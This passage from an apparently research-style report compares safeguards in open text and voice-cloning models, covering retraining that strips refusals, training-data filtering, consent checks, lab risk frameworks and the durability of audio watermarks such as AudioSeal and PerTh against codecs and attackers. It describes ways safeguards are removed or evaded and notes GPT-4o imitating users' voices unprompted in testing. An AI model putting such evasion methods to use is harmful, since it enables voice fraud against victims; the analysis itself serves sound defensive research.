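Researchers have tried to make safety training harder to remove, with limited success. Developers often report that their defences withstand retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both report that when other teams attacked these defences, the best lasted only several hundred training steps. These results are not directly comparable, because one step can use many examples, but a defence that only its developers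 have tested still calls for caution. The defences that lasted longer tended to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent.

The skill needed to remove a safeguard protects less than it might seem to, because Tse and colleagues note that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. They also warn that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can accidentally damage its refusals. They cite evidence that the difference in dangerous capability between a protected model and a stripped one grows with the model's size, so refusals hold back more in larger models and an attacker gains more by removing them.

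Refusals are still useful because they stop people who ask for something harmful on impulse, and they give companies a safer starting point for their products. Classifiers help in the same ways, and many businesses have good reasons to keep them.

Filtering the training data has held up better, at least in biology. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Its filter first searched documents for a list of suspicious terms. One version discarded every document with at least two of them, about 8% of the main training data. In another, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, and the paper found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filtered models remained ignorant about biological threats even after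 retraining on 300 million tokens of text on the subject.

These models were small and, by design, not competitive with the best of their size, so larger ones might relearn or work out more of the missing material. The team also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. None of the defences it tested withstood retraining combined with supplied information. Surviving thousands of steps of retraining is not necessarily strong protection either, since Casper and colleagues estimate that this much retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker would also need suitable training material, and nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is.

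OpenAI's experience with filtering was less encouraging. The company roughly halved the material in several of gpt-oss's biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Once both models had stopped refusing, they did about equally well on biology tests. This finding doesn't contradict the *Deep Ignorance* result, because a model can learn a great deal from the half that remains. It suggests that a developer has to remove nearly everything on a subject, and that models described as trained on filtered data can have very different levels of protection.

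Filtering is also most promising where harm depends on specialised knowledge. Thinking Machines suggests that this is true of much of biology, because a model learns specific procedures and results from particular documents and can't easily deduce them. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out, since defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. A convincing scam message requires hardly any specialised knowledge, so filtering would probably do little to stop a text model from writing one.

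### Text and speech on five measures

The table compares these text models with speech releases, including Zyphra's ZONOS2, Resemble AI's Chatterbox and Mistral's Voxtral. Nobody has audited 500 speech models in the same way, so the speech column covers a smaller, hand-picked set.

| Measure | Open text models | Open speech models | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | Built into gpt-oss, Inkling and GLM-5.3 | None described for ZONOS2 or T5Gemma-TTS | Text |
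| Risk tests before release | Extensive for gpt-oss and Inkling, but rare elsewhere | Developers mainly report sound quality and similarity to the speaker | Text, thanks to a few developers |
| Usage policy | 21% of 500 popular models | Often only a licence and a short warning | Text, by a modest margin |
| Marking of outputs | Not reported for any of ten leading models | On by default in Chatterbox and BanglaBox | Speech |
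| Durability after modification | Weak for refusals, better for filtered knowledge | Weak for watermarks in the code, better for withheld components | Unclear |

Open text models are most clearly ahead of speech models in refusing harmful requests, although neither Casper and colleagues nor Chae and colleagues counted how many open models do this. The lead may matter less for fraud than it appears, because text models learn to refuse requests based on their content. A cloned voice can do harm with an ordinary sentence, such as a request to call back on a new number.

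The best text developers are far ahead of any speech developer discussed here in testing for risks, but the typical text developer may not be. Nine of the ten leading text models from 2025 came with no reported test of harmful retraining. Such tests have also focused mainly on weapons and hacking, and a voice-cloning model would pass them easily because it contains no information about either.

Text models are ahead of speech models on usage policies, partly because most speech developers rely on general-purpose software licences, though most text developers do too. One of the more detailed policies covering a speech model came from a text model. T5Gemma-TTS falls under Google's Gemma terms, which, according to Chae and colleagues, prohibit deception as well as illegal and harmful uses.

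Open speech models do more than text models to mark their outputs. None of the ten developers in the survey by Casper and colleagues reported any method of tracing a model, a category that includes watermarks in generated text. Such watermarks exist, but some depend on code that users can switch off, and others can become undetectable after people compress, fine-tune or merge the model. Chatterbox's audio watermark also depends on code that users can edit, so the difference comes more from whether developers turn watermarks on than from the technology. Much of speech's lead also comes from one company, Resemble AI, whose watermark is used in both Chatterbox and BanglaBox.

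Researchers have measured how much retraining a text model's safeguards can withstand but have rarely done the same for speech, so it is hard to say which field's safeguards are more durable. In both fields, the protections that seem to last longest depend on leaving something out: hazardous knowledge in a filtered text model, and the audio encoder in the downloadable version of Voxtral. Neither protection is permanent, because people can supply the missing knowledge in a prompt, and they can add cloning to a model that lacks it, as Mikheev and colleagues did.

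## Why do speech developers build in less protection?

Harmful requests to a text model, such as a question about how to make a nerve agent, are often recognisable from their wording. A request to clone a voice consists of a sentence and a recording, and the harm usually depends on whether the speaker agreed and whether the result will deceive a listener. Neither the sentence nor the recording shows this. That makes the speech developer's task harder, but it explains only part of the gap. Priorities, budgets, customers and research habits matter too.

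### One sentence from three users

Suppose three people each want a cloning model to say "I've had an accident, please send money".

A novelist producing an audiobook clones the voice of an actor she has hired to play a character, using a clip of the actor speaking. The actor has agreed, and listeners know that the story is invented. A man who has lost his speech to motor neurone disease clones his own voice from a clip of an old home video. He uses it to ask his sister to pay for a taxi because he has just damaged his car, and the message is true. A fraudster clones a student's voice from a clip in a social media post and plays the generated speech to the student's grandmother over the phone.

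The text is identical in all three cases. The clips differ, but the encoder turns each one into numbers that describe how a voice sounds, not who is typing, how that person got the clip or who will hear the result. The model therefore can't refuse the fraudster without also refusing the novelist and the patient. More training can't solve this, because the information that separates the three users never reaches the model. Asking users to explain their purpose would help only if fraudsters answered honestly.

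A check for the speaker's consent can also block voice clones that deceive nobody and allow ones used for fraud. It would stop a comedian who clones a politician's voice without permission for an obvious parody. But it would allow bank fraud if an actor agreed to the cloning of her voice without knowing that the buyer would use it to pose as a bank's security department.

Hosted services can avoid part of the problem by requiring evidence from outside the request. To clone a voice on OpenAI's developer platform, a customer must upload a second recording in which the voice's owner reads a set sentence giving consent. The platform rejects the request if the speakers in the two recordings don't match, and only eligible customers can use the feature. These checks provide evidence of the speaker's consent but no information about the listener.

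The argument from missing information doesn't apply to every text, though. Threats and racist abuse, for example, are harmful whoever reads them out, and a filter could catch many of these from the words alone. According to *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (2025), conventional TTS models refused none of the harmful texts that researchers gave them, while speech-capable chat models often refused.

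Text developers also receive requests that look innocent. An email with the same plea for money is just as hard to judge as the audio, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did worst on non-violent wrongdoing, the category closest to fraud. Text developers train their models to refuse the harmful requests they can recognise and accept that others will get through. Speech developers could do the same. They could also watermark the audio of all three users without judging any of the requests. The fact that consent can't be seen in a request is therefore a good explanation for the lack of refusals in cases like the grandmother's, but it doesn't explain why a watermark is missing.

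Ordinary speech training also counts a refusal as a mistake. Developers want a TTS model to read out exactly the text it receives, and they score it by word error rate, which compares the words in the audio with the words in the text. A model that apologized instead of reading a plea for money would get almost every word wrong. A developer who wants refusals has to train the model to go against its main objective, or put a separate filter in front of it, which anyone with the inference code can delete.

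### What chat models inherited from text

Chat models that speak are easier to protect because they can carry over refusals they learned from text. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, handles text and audio in a single network. To test its spoken refusals, OpenAI converted its existing text tests into speech and scored transcripts of the answers. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio. It was also about equally good in both at not refusing harmless requests. Testers noticed anecdotally that background noise, echoes and interruptions could weaken the safeguards.

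Open chat models that accept speech have inherited refusals less evenly. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compared Microsoft's Phi4 with Alibaba's Qwen2 and found that Phi4 generally refused more. Both refused requests on some topics, including financial crime and privacy violations, more often than others. Phi4's answers tended to be more toxic when prompts were spoken and Qwen2's when they were written, though the differences were small.

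All of these refusals concern the words, so OpenAI had to control whose voice the model uses separately. During testing, GPT-4o occasionally began imitating the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI trained the model to keep to the voice sample in its instructions, using preset voices that the company had made with actors. It also built a classifier that checks the audio as the model generates it and blocks the output if the speaker doesn't match the chosen voice.

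In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so 4 or 5 of every 100 alarms were false. OpenAI acknowledged that these false alarms would cut off some conversations, especially in languages other than English.

The classifier works because it checks only whether a voice is one of OpenAI's own. It doesn't have to determine whether the speaker agreed, which can't be done from audio. The publisher of a general cloning model has no list of approved voices to check against, because the model is meant to accept new ones. A publisher could block specific voices, but that would protect only the people on the list. With a downloaded model, the classifier would also be one more program that the user could leave out.

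OpenAI has kept the same basic approach since then and added to it. GPT-Live, its voice model from July 2026, still uses predefined voices in ChatGPT, with safeguards against imitating real people. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that testers tried misuses including impersonation and scams on the model without its outer layer of safeguards. The company judged that the model already followed its policies on voice cloning and impersonation by default, so it put more work into the risks of sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. The summary of these tests gives no figures. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that the company also began adding SynthID, an audio watermark, to supported audio on 31 July.

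Developers who build on OpenAI's models now have more freedom in choosing voices than ChatGPT users. They can clone a voice with a consent recording or create one from a written description of its accent, pitch and texture, although OpenAI tells them not to describe a named person. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) reports that classifiers can halt a live conversation that breaks the company's rules on harmful content. A company can combine cloning with this kind of protection only while it runs the model itself.

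### Do the leading labs count impersonation as a serious risk?

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangers they test for before releasing a model. If these frameworks covered impersonation, speech developers would have a standard to copy.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas in which a model could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it covers more areas with a lower bar for harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar scope.

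| Framework | Harm it is meant to prevent | Risk areas | Closest thing to impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack, AI self-improvement | Social engineering (tricking people into giving access), as one step in a long autonomous attack |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | Cyber attack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Influence operations and election interference |
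| Google, Frontier Safety | Significant or severe harm, described through specific scenarios | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber attack, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Manipulation that could cause large-scale harm |

None of the three includes impersonation as a risk area. The closest is harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind (2026) describes as systematically changing people's beliefs and behaviour. A fake call from a relative does change what the victim believes, but a company could test thoroughly for political persuasion without checking whether its model can copy a voice. OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing beforehand. Publishers of open weights can't monitor use after release, so this approach is of little use to them.

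Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* likewise concentrates on catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and its research on social effects.

The thresholds help explain the omission. If each fraud costs a family $10,000, it would take 100,000 separate incidents to reach $1 billion and 10 million to reach $100 billion. These losses can add up to a serious social problem without any one of them coming near the level at which these frameworks apply.

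OpenAI also tracks a danger only if people couldn't have caused the same harm with the tools available in 2021. Impersonation might fail this test as well, because scammers were already posing as relatives over the phone, and researchers had published a system in 2018 that could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. But OpenAI's definition also covers the scale of the harm, its cost and who is able to cause it. Convincing clones made on an ordinary laptop are arguably new in all three respects.

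OpenAI used to track persuasion as a separate risk, and in 2024 it tested GPT-4o's voice for it on more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races. The AI's audio clips shifted their political preferences 78% as much as human clips did, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human ones. OpenAI rated the voice as low risk. But even this test had little bearing on fraud, because a scammer who clones a grandson's voice doesn't need to argue well if the grandmother believes it's him.

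In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it didn't meet the definition of severe harm. The company said it would handle the issue by setting rules for the use of its products, investigating misuse and working on wider solutions such as labelling AI content. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI appeared to be treating persuasion as a social or regulatory matter instead of a core risk.

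Other developers' frameworks are similarly narrow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies typically monitor two to four kinds of risk and rarely explain why they leave others out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for documenting their reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a minority of frameworks cover unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. Both can harm people one at a time, as voice fraud does, so a company could also include impersonation in its framework.

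The leading labs do not ignore impersonation. OpenAI restricts voices in ChatGPT and had testers attempt impersonation, though it did both outside its main risk framework. According to the OpenAI document, the company's wider safety work deals with many harms below the framework's threshold.

The frameworks also don't bind Zyphra, Resemble AI or a university laboratory, so their influence on what these developers leave out is probably indirect. A speech developer looking for an example to follow will find detailed public procedures for testing whether a model helps with weapons or hacking, but much less about when a voice-cloning model is safe to publish.

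### Small models and small teams

Most open speech models are much smaller than the leading text models. Chatterbox has about half a billion parameters and ZONOS2 has 8 billion, while the text model Inkling has 975 billion. Some of the teams are small too. The report on T5Gemma-TTS has two authors, Arata and Kurihara.

Published figures for training compute are scarce, but a rough estimate is possible for ZONOS2. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each step in a sequence. ZONOS2 has about 900 million active parameters, and Zyphra trained it on more than 6 million hours (2.16 × 10¹⁰ seconds) of speech. If the model processed 12.5 frames per second of speech, as Voxtral does, one pass through the data would take 6 × (9 × 10⁸) × (2.7 × 10¹¹), or about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations. At 100 frames per second, it would take about 1.2 × 10²².

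A data-centre processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second could do this in roughly 1,000 to 8,000 hours, which would cost between $3,000 and $24,000 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. The real project must have cost a good deal more, because this estimate leaves out repeated passes, failed experiments, data preparation and salaries. But a small company could afford even a computing bill ten times higher.

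Speech models like these also fall outside rules aimed at large models because they take little compute to train. The EU counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and currently presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The lower threshold is about 8 to 70 times the estimated training compute of ZONOS2.

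A small budget does rule out some kinds of protection. For GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers who spoke 45 languages between them. Thinking Machines had four organisations examine Inkling. Two researchers can't arrange anything comparable, and for a small company, extensive testing might cost more than the final training run.

But a developer's size doesn't predict very well whether its model has safeguards. The report on Mistral's *Voxtral TTS* lists 187 authors, though some may work elsewhere in the company and not have built the model. VentureBeat, a technology news site, put Mistral's value at $13.8 billion when it released Voxtral. Mistral could have paid for extensive misuse tests, yet its download page has only one sentence about misuse. It did withhold the audio encoder, but doing so costs nothing. The much smaller BanglaBox project kept Chatterbox's watermark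 without any additional training. A lack of money can explain why a developer doesn't hire a hundred testers, but it doesn't justify omitting a watermark that someone else has already built and published for free.

### Customers, users and rival models

Companies that give models away usually hope to earn money from them indirectly. According to VentureBeat, Mistral uses open weights to attract developers and then charges for customisation, hosting and other services. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told the site that when a product is open source and cheap, "people adopt it and people build on it". This gives a company a reason to avoid anything that makes a model harder to try. A developer who has to register, record the speaker's consent and wait for approval can easily download a rival model that requires none of this.

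Commercial interests can also lead a company to release less. Mistral published its earlier Voxtral models, which process speech but don't generate it, under the Apache 2.0 licence, but chose a non-commercial licence for Voxtral TTS. Businesses can instead pay $0.016 per 1,000 characters to use the model on Mistral's servers, according to Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model*. They also have to use Mistral's servers to create a new voice, and the free model's download page directs anyone who wants one to the paid platform.

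At that price, turning a 500,000-character novel into audio would cost $8, and reading out a 200-character plea for money would cost about a third of a cent. The charge won't deter a fraudster, but having to use an account that Mistral can monitor might. Keeping cloning on the paid platform therefore helps both Mistral's sales and the people whose voices others might copy.

Sales may not have been the motive. Mistral attributes the non-commercial licence to the terms of the datasets behind its preset voices. Those terms would explain the licence but not the missing encoder, which is part of a codec that Mistral developed itself. The company could have withheld the encoder to prevent misuse, to sell customisation or both, and its decision doesn't show which mattered more. The decision does suggest that developers are more willing to hold back a component when they can charge for access to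 it, an incentive that a university team with nothing to sell doesn't have.

Users press developers for fewer restrictions. On Voxtral's Hugging Face discussion page, a thread titled "Why not open source" received 12 approving reactions and 16 comments. Other users asked how to make new voices and why cloning wasn't working. Slator found similar complaints on Reddit about the missing cloning feature and the licence.

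ByteDance faced a more detailed request over MegaTTS3, whose encoder it withheld because of security concerns. In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, a user called twpc argued that openness would let the community find and fix vulnerabilities, and that people couldn't fully use or study the model without the encoder. twpc is right about the limits on use and study, but the argument about vulnerabilities is less convincing. Public inspection can help fix software bugs, but an encoder that helps a fraudster copy a voice is working as intended. Open study might still lead to better detectors or show which voices are easiest to copy.

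A few threads can't show how most users feel, since people who are content with the preset voices have little reason to post. But these are the comments developers see after adding a restriction. Most of the people whose voices the restriction protects don't know the model exists, so they don't write to thank the developer.

Research habits also seem to lead developers to build in less protection, although the evidence is a handful of recent reports, not a survey of the field. Speech researchers compare models on how clearly they speak, how natural they sound and how closely they match the reference speaker. A higher similarity score counts as progress, but it also means a better impersonation. A report can look complete to readers without a misuse test. For example, Zyphra's report on ZONOS3-Mini, the smaller model that followed ZONOS2, is detailed but contains no such test.

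Researchers also need models they can download and run. Clark and colleagues, for example, could still test VibeVoice after Microsoft withdrew its code. A consent check would hinder such tests, because researchers use existing collections of recordings and usually can't ask each speaker to read out a consent statement. A watermark would interfere less, although it could slightly affect measurements of sound quality.

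These habits can change. Text researchers care just as much about scores, but they have built tests for refusals and dangerous knowledge as well as ability. Speech researchers could similarly test whether a watermark survives ordinary editing, or whether a model will clone a speaker from a clip with no record of consent. Until readers and reviewers expect such results, a team will get less credit for spending a month on them than for spending it on speaker similarity.

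### What open speech models make possible

Developers also publish speech models because people benefit from them. For example, a hosted service that is careful about consent may poorly serve patients who have lost their speech. OpenAI requires the owner of a voice to read its consent sentence aloud and rejects any departure from the wording. Someone who can no longer speak can't do this, even if they have hours of old recordings and the right to use them, and someone whose speech has become slurred might fail too. A provider could make exceptions after checking medical evidence, but an open model lets the patient or a relative create the voice at home.

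A downloaded voice also keeps working if the developer closes its service. When Resemble AI stopped selling synthetic speech, people who had downloaded Chatterbox could still run it. The power to withdraw a model safeguards other people, but it is a danger to anyone who depends on a synthetic voice for every conversation.

Companies tend to support the languages that bring in the most customers. Voxtral covers nine, and users on Hugging Face have asked about Turkish, the handling of Arabic dialects and how to adapt the model to a new language. OpenAI lists its consent sentence in 16 languages, which don't include Turkish, Arabic or Bangla. The BanglaBox team could fill the gap for Bangla because Chatterbox was free to adapt. A company can also serve a neglected language without releasing weights, as Saygili and colleagues did with a Turkish cloning model that their company keeps on its own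 servers. But a language with few paying customers may never attract such a company.

Privacy is another benefit. In compressed form, Voxtral needs about 3 gigabytes of memory and can run on a laptop or phone, Stock told VentureBeat. Banks, hospitals and government offices often don't want to send recordings to an outside company, and Stock presented it as an advantage that Mistral can't see what they do with the model: "We see nothing." Mistral also couldn't see what a fraudster did with it, so the company can't promise customers this kind of privacy and also watch for misuse.

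Open models can also help people build detectors for fake speech. A detector needs many examples of synthetic speech to learn from. With the weights, its developers can generate as many as they like, in different languages and with different kinds of background noise, and they know exactly which model made each clip. A hosted provider could also supply examples, but it might limit access or change the model without warning. If the finished detector is public, however, fraudsters can test new versions of a clip against it until one passes as real.

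These benefits are a stronger argument against some safeguards than others. Withholding the encoder would prevent the patient from recreating his voice, and a compulsory consent recording could do the same. A default watermark would leave him able to speak, and wouldn't stop anyone from adding a language, working offline or training a detector. It could still cause him trouble if other companies used it crudely. For example, a bank that hung up on every caller with a watermarked voice would block some fraud, but would also turn away a customer who has no other voice.

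## Do audio watermarks survive once the weights are public?

The watermark in an open speech model can fail in two ways. Whoever runs the model can delete the step that adds the mark, as with Chatterbox, so there is nothing to detect. The mark can also be lost later, when a phone line, an app or another AI model processes the recording.

Publishing the weights and code causes the first problem. The second also affects hosted services. Researchers have made real progress on the second problem since 2025, but much less on the first.

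### How AudioSeal marks speech

AudioSeal is a useful example because its developers described it in detail and many later studies compare their own marks with it. In *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) trained AudioSeal's two neural networks, a generator and a detector, together. The generator takes a finished recording and produces a very quiet waveform of the same length. Adding the two gives the marked recording. The detector takes any recording and scores each of its 16,000 samples per second from 0 to 1 for how likely that sample is to carry the mark. By default, a clip counts as marked if its average score is above 0.5. The detector can also locate a short synthetic passage spliced into a longer real recording.

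In each training step, the generator marks a one-second clip. The program then picks five stretches of a tenth of a second. It replaces each with the original unmarked audio (40% of the time), silence (20%) or sound from another clip (20%), or leaves it alone (20%). This trains the detector to find exactly where the mark starts and stops. Next, the program applies a common edit to the clip, such as an echo, a filter or added noise. The detector scores the result, and the program adjusts both the generator and the detector to reduce the total of several penalties, known as losses.

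Four of the losses keep the mark inaudible. One limits the size of the added signal, another compares the clip's frequencies before and after marking, and a third comes from an extra network that learns to tell marked speech from unmarked. The fourth has the largest weight and relies on auditory masking, which is when a louder sound stops people from hearing a quiet one at the same time and frequencies. It measures how loud the mark is relative to the speech in each short window and frequency band, and penalises the mark most heavily where it stands out.

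A fifth loss trains the detector. For a marked sample, it equals the negative logarithm of the detector's score, so a correct score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a wrong score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. San Roman and colleagues gave this loss the same weight as the loudness loss.

AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message, which allows 65,536 different identifiers for models or customers. Each bit selects one of two learned vectors, and the generator incorporates the sum of the 16 vectors into its signal. The detector has 16 extra outputs for reading the bits, trained with a separate loss. Because these are separate from the score for whether a mark is present, the detector can detect a marked clip even when it can't read the message. Reading the message is harder than detecting the mark. With 10,000 possible identifiers and edited audio, AudioSeal detected and correctly attributed only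 56% of clips.

Listeners rated the quality of watermarked speech at 77 out of 100 on average, against 80 for the originals. Across unedited audio and 14 kinds of edits, the detector was right 96% of the time on average. It was nearly perfect after MP3 compression but only 61% accurate after a filter removed low frequencies. These accuracy figures are somewhat higher than they would be in practice, because San Roman and colleagues chose the best detection threshold separately for each edit, and nobody knows in advance how a real recording has been edited.

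### What is public about PerTh

Chatterbox uses a different mark, PerTh, which changes the strength of particular frequencies rather than working directly on the waveform as AudioSeal does. *PerTh Multimodal* (Meade, 2026) reports that it changes only low frequencies, which makes the mark difficult to remove without distorting the speech. PerTh also relies on auditory masking, and Resemble AI trained it on deliberately damaged audio, as San Roman and colleagues did with AudioSeal.

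PerTh comes in two versions. One only shows whether a watermark is present, and the other carries a fixed-length message, such as 16 bits. Resemble AI's free package, *Perth*, includes only the first.

Resemble AI's own accounts of PerTh's durability don't fully agree. *PerTh Watermarker* claims close to 100% recovery across tests that include pitch changes, added noise and a filter that removes high frequencies. But Meade, the company's director of machine learning, writes that all three consistently weakened the first version, released in 2023. The recovery claim may refer to the version Meade's team rebuilt in 2026, which the company offers through its paid interface. However, the company's *Resemble Watermarker* describes the mark in Chatterbox as open source and audio-only, which suggests that the free model still uses the older version.

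The package contains the detector as well as the marking tool, under the MIT licence. San Roman and colleagues recommend publishing the training code but keeping the detector's weights secret. In their tests, attackers who had AudioSeal's detector could usually defeat it without noticeably harming the sound, while attackers without it had to degrade the audio a good deal. But if the detector is secret, a bank or journalist can check a recording only by asking whoever holds the detector. Resemble AI chose to let everyone check, which is reasonable for a mark that any Chatterbox user can leave out.

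### How often would a detector raise a false alarm?

Suppose a detector looks for a specific 16-bit message. If unmarked audio produces random bits, all 16 will match by chance in about one of every 2¹⁶, or 65,536, clips, which is about 15 in a million. A watermarked clip may lose a bit or two in practice, so the detector might accept one error. There are 16 ways to get exactly one bit wrong, so the detector would then accept 17 messages instead of one, raising the false-alarm rate to about 259 in a million.

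Meade reports that the 16-bit version of PerTh recovers each bit more than 97% of the time under ideal conditions, but sometimes less than 80% after difficult audio processing. The table shows how often a detector would find a real mark in each case, assuming bit errors are independent. For 13, 14 and 15 bits, the 97% column matches the detection rates Meade published.

| Bits that must match | False alarms per million unmarked clips | Marks found if 97% of bits survive | Marks found if 80% survive |
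|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 15 | 61% | 3% |
| 15 | 259 | 92% | 14% |
| 14 | 2,090 | 99% | 35% |
| 13 | 10,635 | 99.9% | 60% |

Resemble AI recommends 13 bits as the default. That would suit a company checking whether a few suspicious clips came from its own service, but it would produce too many false alarms for a phone network. Suppose a network carries 10 million calls a day, and 1,000 of them contain a marked clone. Requiring 13 bits would catch nearly all of the clones but also flag about 106,000 ordinary calls. Requiring 15 would catch 918 clones and flag about 2,600 ordinary calls, so roughly three out of four alarms would be false. Requiring all 16 would catch 614 clones and flag about 150 ordinary calls. A network could reasonably use such an alarm to show a warning or prompt a second check, but not to cut off the call.

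A court usually has one recording, so a 15-in-a-million chance that an unmarked recording would match sounds more conclusive than it is. The chance that a matching recording is unmarked is a different figure, which also depends on how investigators found the recording. If they scanned a million clips, they should expect about 15 accidental matches. If they compared one clip with the identifiers of 1,000 customers, the chance of at least one accidental match would be 1.5%, or about 23% if they allowed one wrong bit.

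Watermarks can also be forged, which is a problem for a court. The free PerTh package can mark any audio file, including a real recording. A politician caught on tape could mark a copy and claim the speech was synthetic. Meade acknowledges that PerTh's messages are effectively public and that its decoding is too imperfect to work with ordinary digital signatures. For strong proof of ownership, Meade recommends a separate watermarking model for each customer.

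This arithmetic also holds only if unmarked audio gives random bits, and processing can make that untrue. After the filter that removes low frequencies, AudioSeal's presence detector flagged 60% of unmarked clips at the threshold that gave the best overall accuracy. A detector therefore needs to be tested on unmarked recordings that have been through the same phone lines and apps as the calls it will check.

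A missing watermark is even less informative than a detected one. Many open speech models add no watermark, so a bank that finds none in a voice learns almost nothing about whether the voice is real.

### From a phone line to a neural codec

A traditional phone line discards much of the audio signal that a watermark could use. According to *Multilingual Voicemail and Answering Machine Detection via Pretrained Audio Embeddings* (2026), the standard telephone codec, G.711, takes 8,000 samples per second, keeps only frequencies between 300 and 3,400 hertz, and compresses each sample from 16 bits to 8. A watermark placed above that frequency range is therefore lost during the call.

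*Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (2026) shows how much the choice of frequencies matters. Its standard mark uses a band from 2,153 to 7,321 hertz, which held only 4.5% of the energy in recordings of phone calls. A lower band designed for telephones held 94.4%. With the mark in that band, the detector verified all 72 phone clips, even after each of eight kinds of further processing, though measured sound quality fell slightly. This shows that a phone call need not destroy a watermark, but the test was small, with 72 clips from one collection.

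Internet calls use a range of codecs, and some damage watermarks more than G.711 does. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) tested a mark meant to protect smartphone users from voice scams. Its detector found 93% of marks in clean audio, with 1% false alarms. It found 98% after G.711 but only 1% after AAC, a common format for compressing audio files. The developers concluded that making the mark harder to hear also made it easier for heavy compression to destroy.

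Neural codecs are harder for watermarks to survive. These codecs, including the one inside Voxtral, rebuild the waveform from a short sequence of tokens. They preserve what listeners notice, so they can discard a watermark designed to be inaudible. In *NeuMark* (2026), watermarks such as AudioSeal held up well after ordinary filtering and compression but did far worse after neural codecs. Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026), in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, found the same pattern and reduced the damage by placing the watermark in a codec's internal representation of the sound.

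Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks under Speech Enhancement*, tested PerTh independently of Resemble AI. They marked 200 clips of people reading audiobooks and set each detector to a 1% false alarm rate. Before any processing, the detectors found at least 99.5% of the marks. After one pass through the neural codec EnCodec at a fairly high quality setting, the detectors found 100% of AudioSeal's marks and 60% of PerTh's. For three of the other four watermarks tested, detection fell to 10% or less. Some other widely available processing damaged both AudioSeal's and PerTh's marks more.

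By contrast, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction*, reported a detection rate of only 0.3% for AudioSeal after EnCodec. The two results are probably compatible. Zhong and colleagues used AudioSeal's presence score. Liu and colleagues measured how many bits of the message survived, and their detection rates match what one would get by requiring at least 14 correct bits out of 16. EnCodec can apparently scramble AudioSeal's message while leaving enough of the signal to show that a mark was there. A bank that only wants a warning needs the presence score, but police trying to trace an account need the message. (The two teams may also have used different codec settings.)

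Other results are harder to reconcile. San Roman and colleagues reported 99% accuracy for AudioSeal after speeding up the audio by 25%, while *AudioNoisePrints* (2026) found that the mark failed completely after a far smaller change of speed. In *CRAW* (2026), AudioSeal's score barely changed or fell to about a tenth, depending on where the clip was cropped. Small differences in software and test design seem to have large effects, so a developer's own robustness figures are a weak guide to how a mark will perform elsewhere.

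In the broadest survey, *SoK* (2025), Wen, Innuganti and colleagues reproduced nine watermarks and tested them on more than 200,000 marked clips, using two collections of speech and one of singing. They applied 22 kinds of distortion in 109 configurations, including digital edits, playing the audio through a loudspeaker and re-recording it, and conversion by other AI models. No watermark withstood every distortion. Wen and colleagues doubt that marks can protect creators' rights in the long term, because nobody can repair a mark in audio that is already circulating.

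This standard is demanding because the survey assumed an attacker who wants to remove the mark. A mark that survives MP3 compression and a phone line would still make clips detectable when people don't try to remove it. Newer marks also do better. *GAMW* (2026) describes a 16-bit mark added during speech generation. After the audio was passed through EnCodec, the detector read 97% of the bits correctly on one speech model and 94% on another, compared with about 60% for the best older method. If 14 bits must match, a detector with 97% bit accuracy would detect nearly every marked clip, compared with about one in fifty at 60%.

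### Teaching the model to mark its own speech

An in-weights watermark, which the model has learned to produce itself, would deal with the first problem, because a user couldn't remove it by deleting a line from the inference code.

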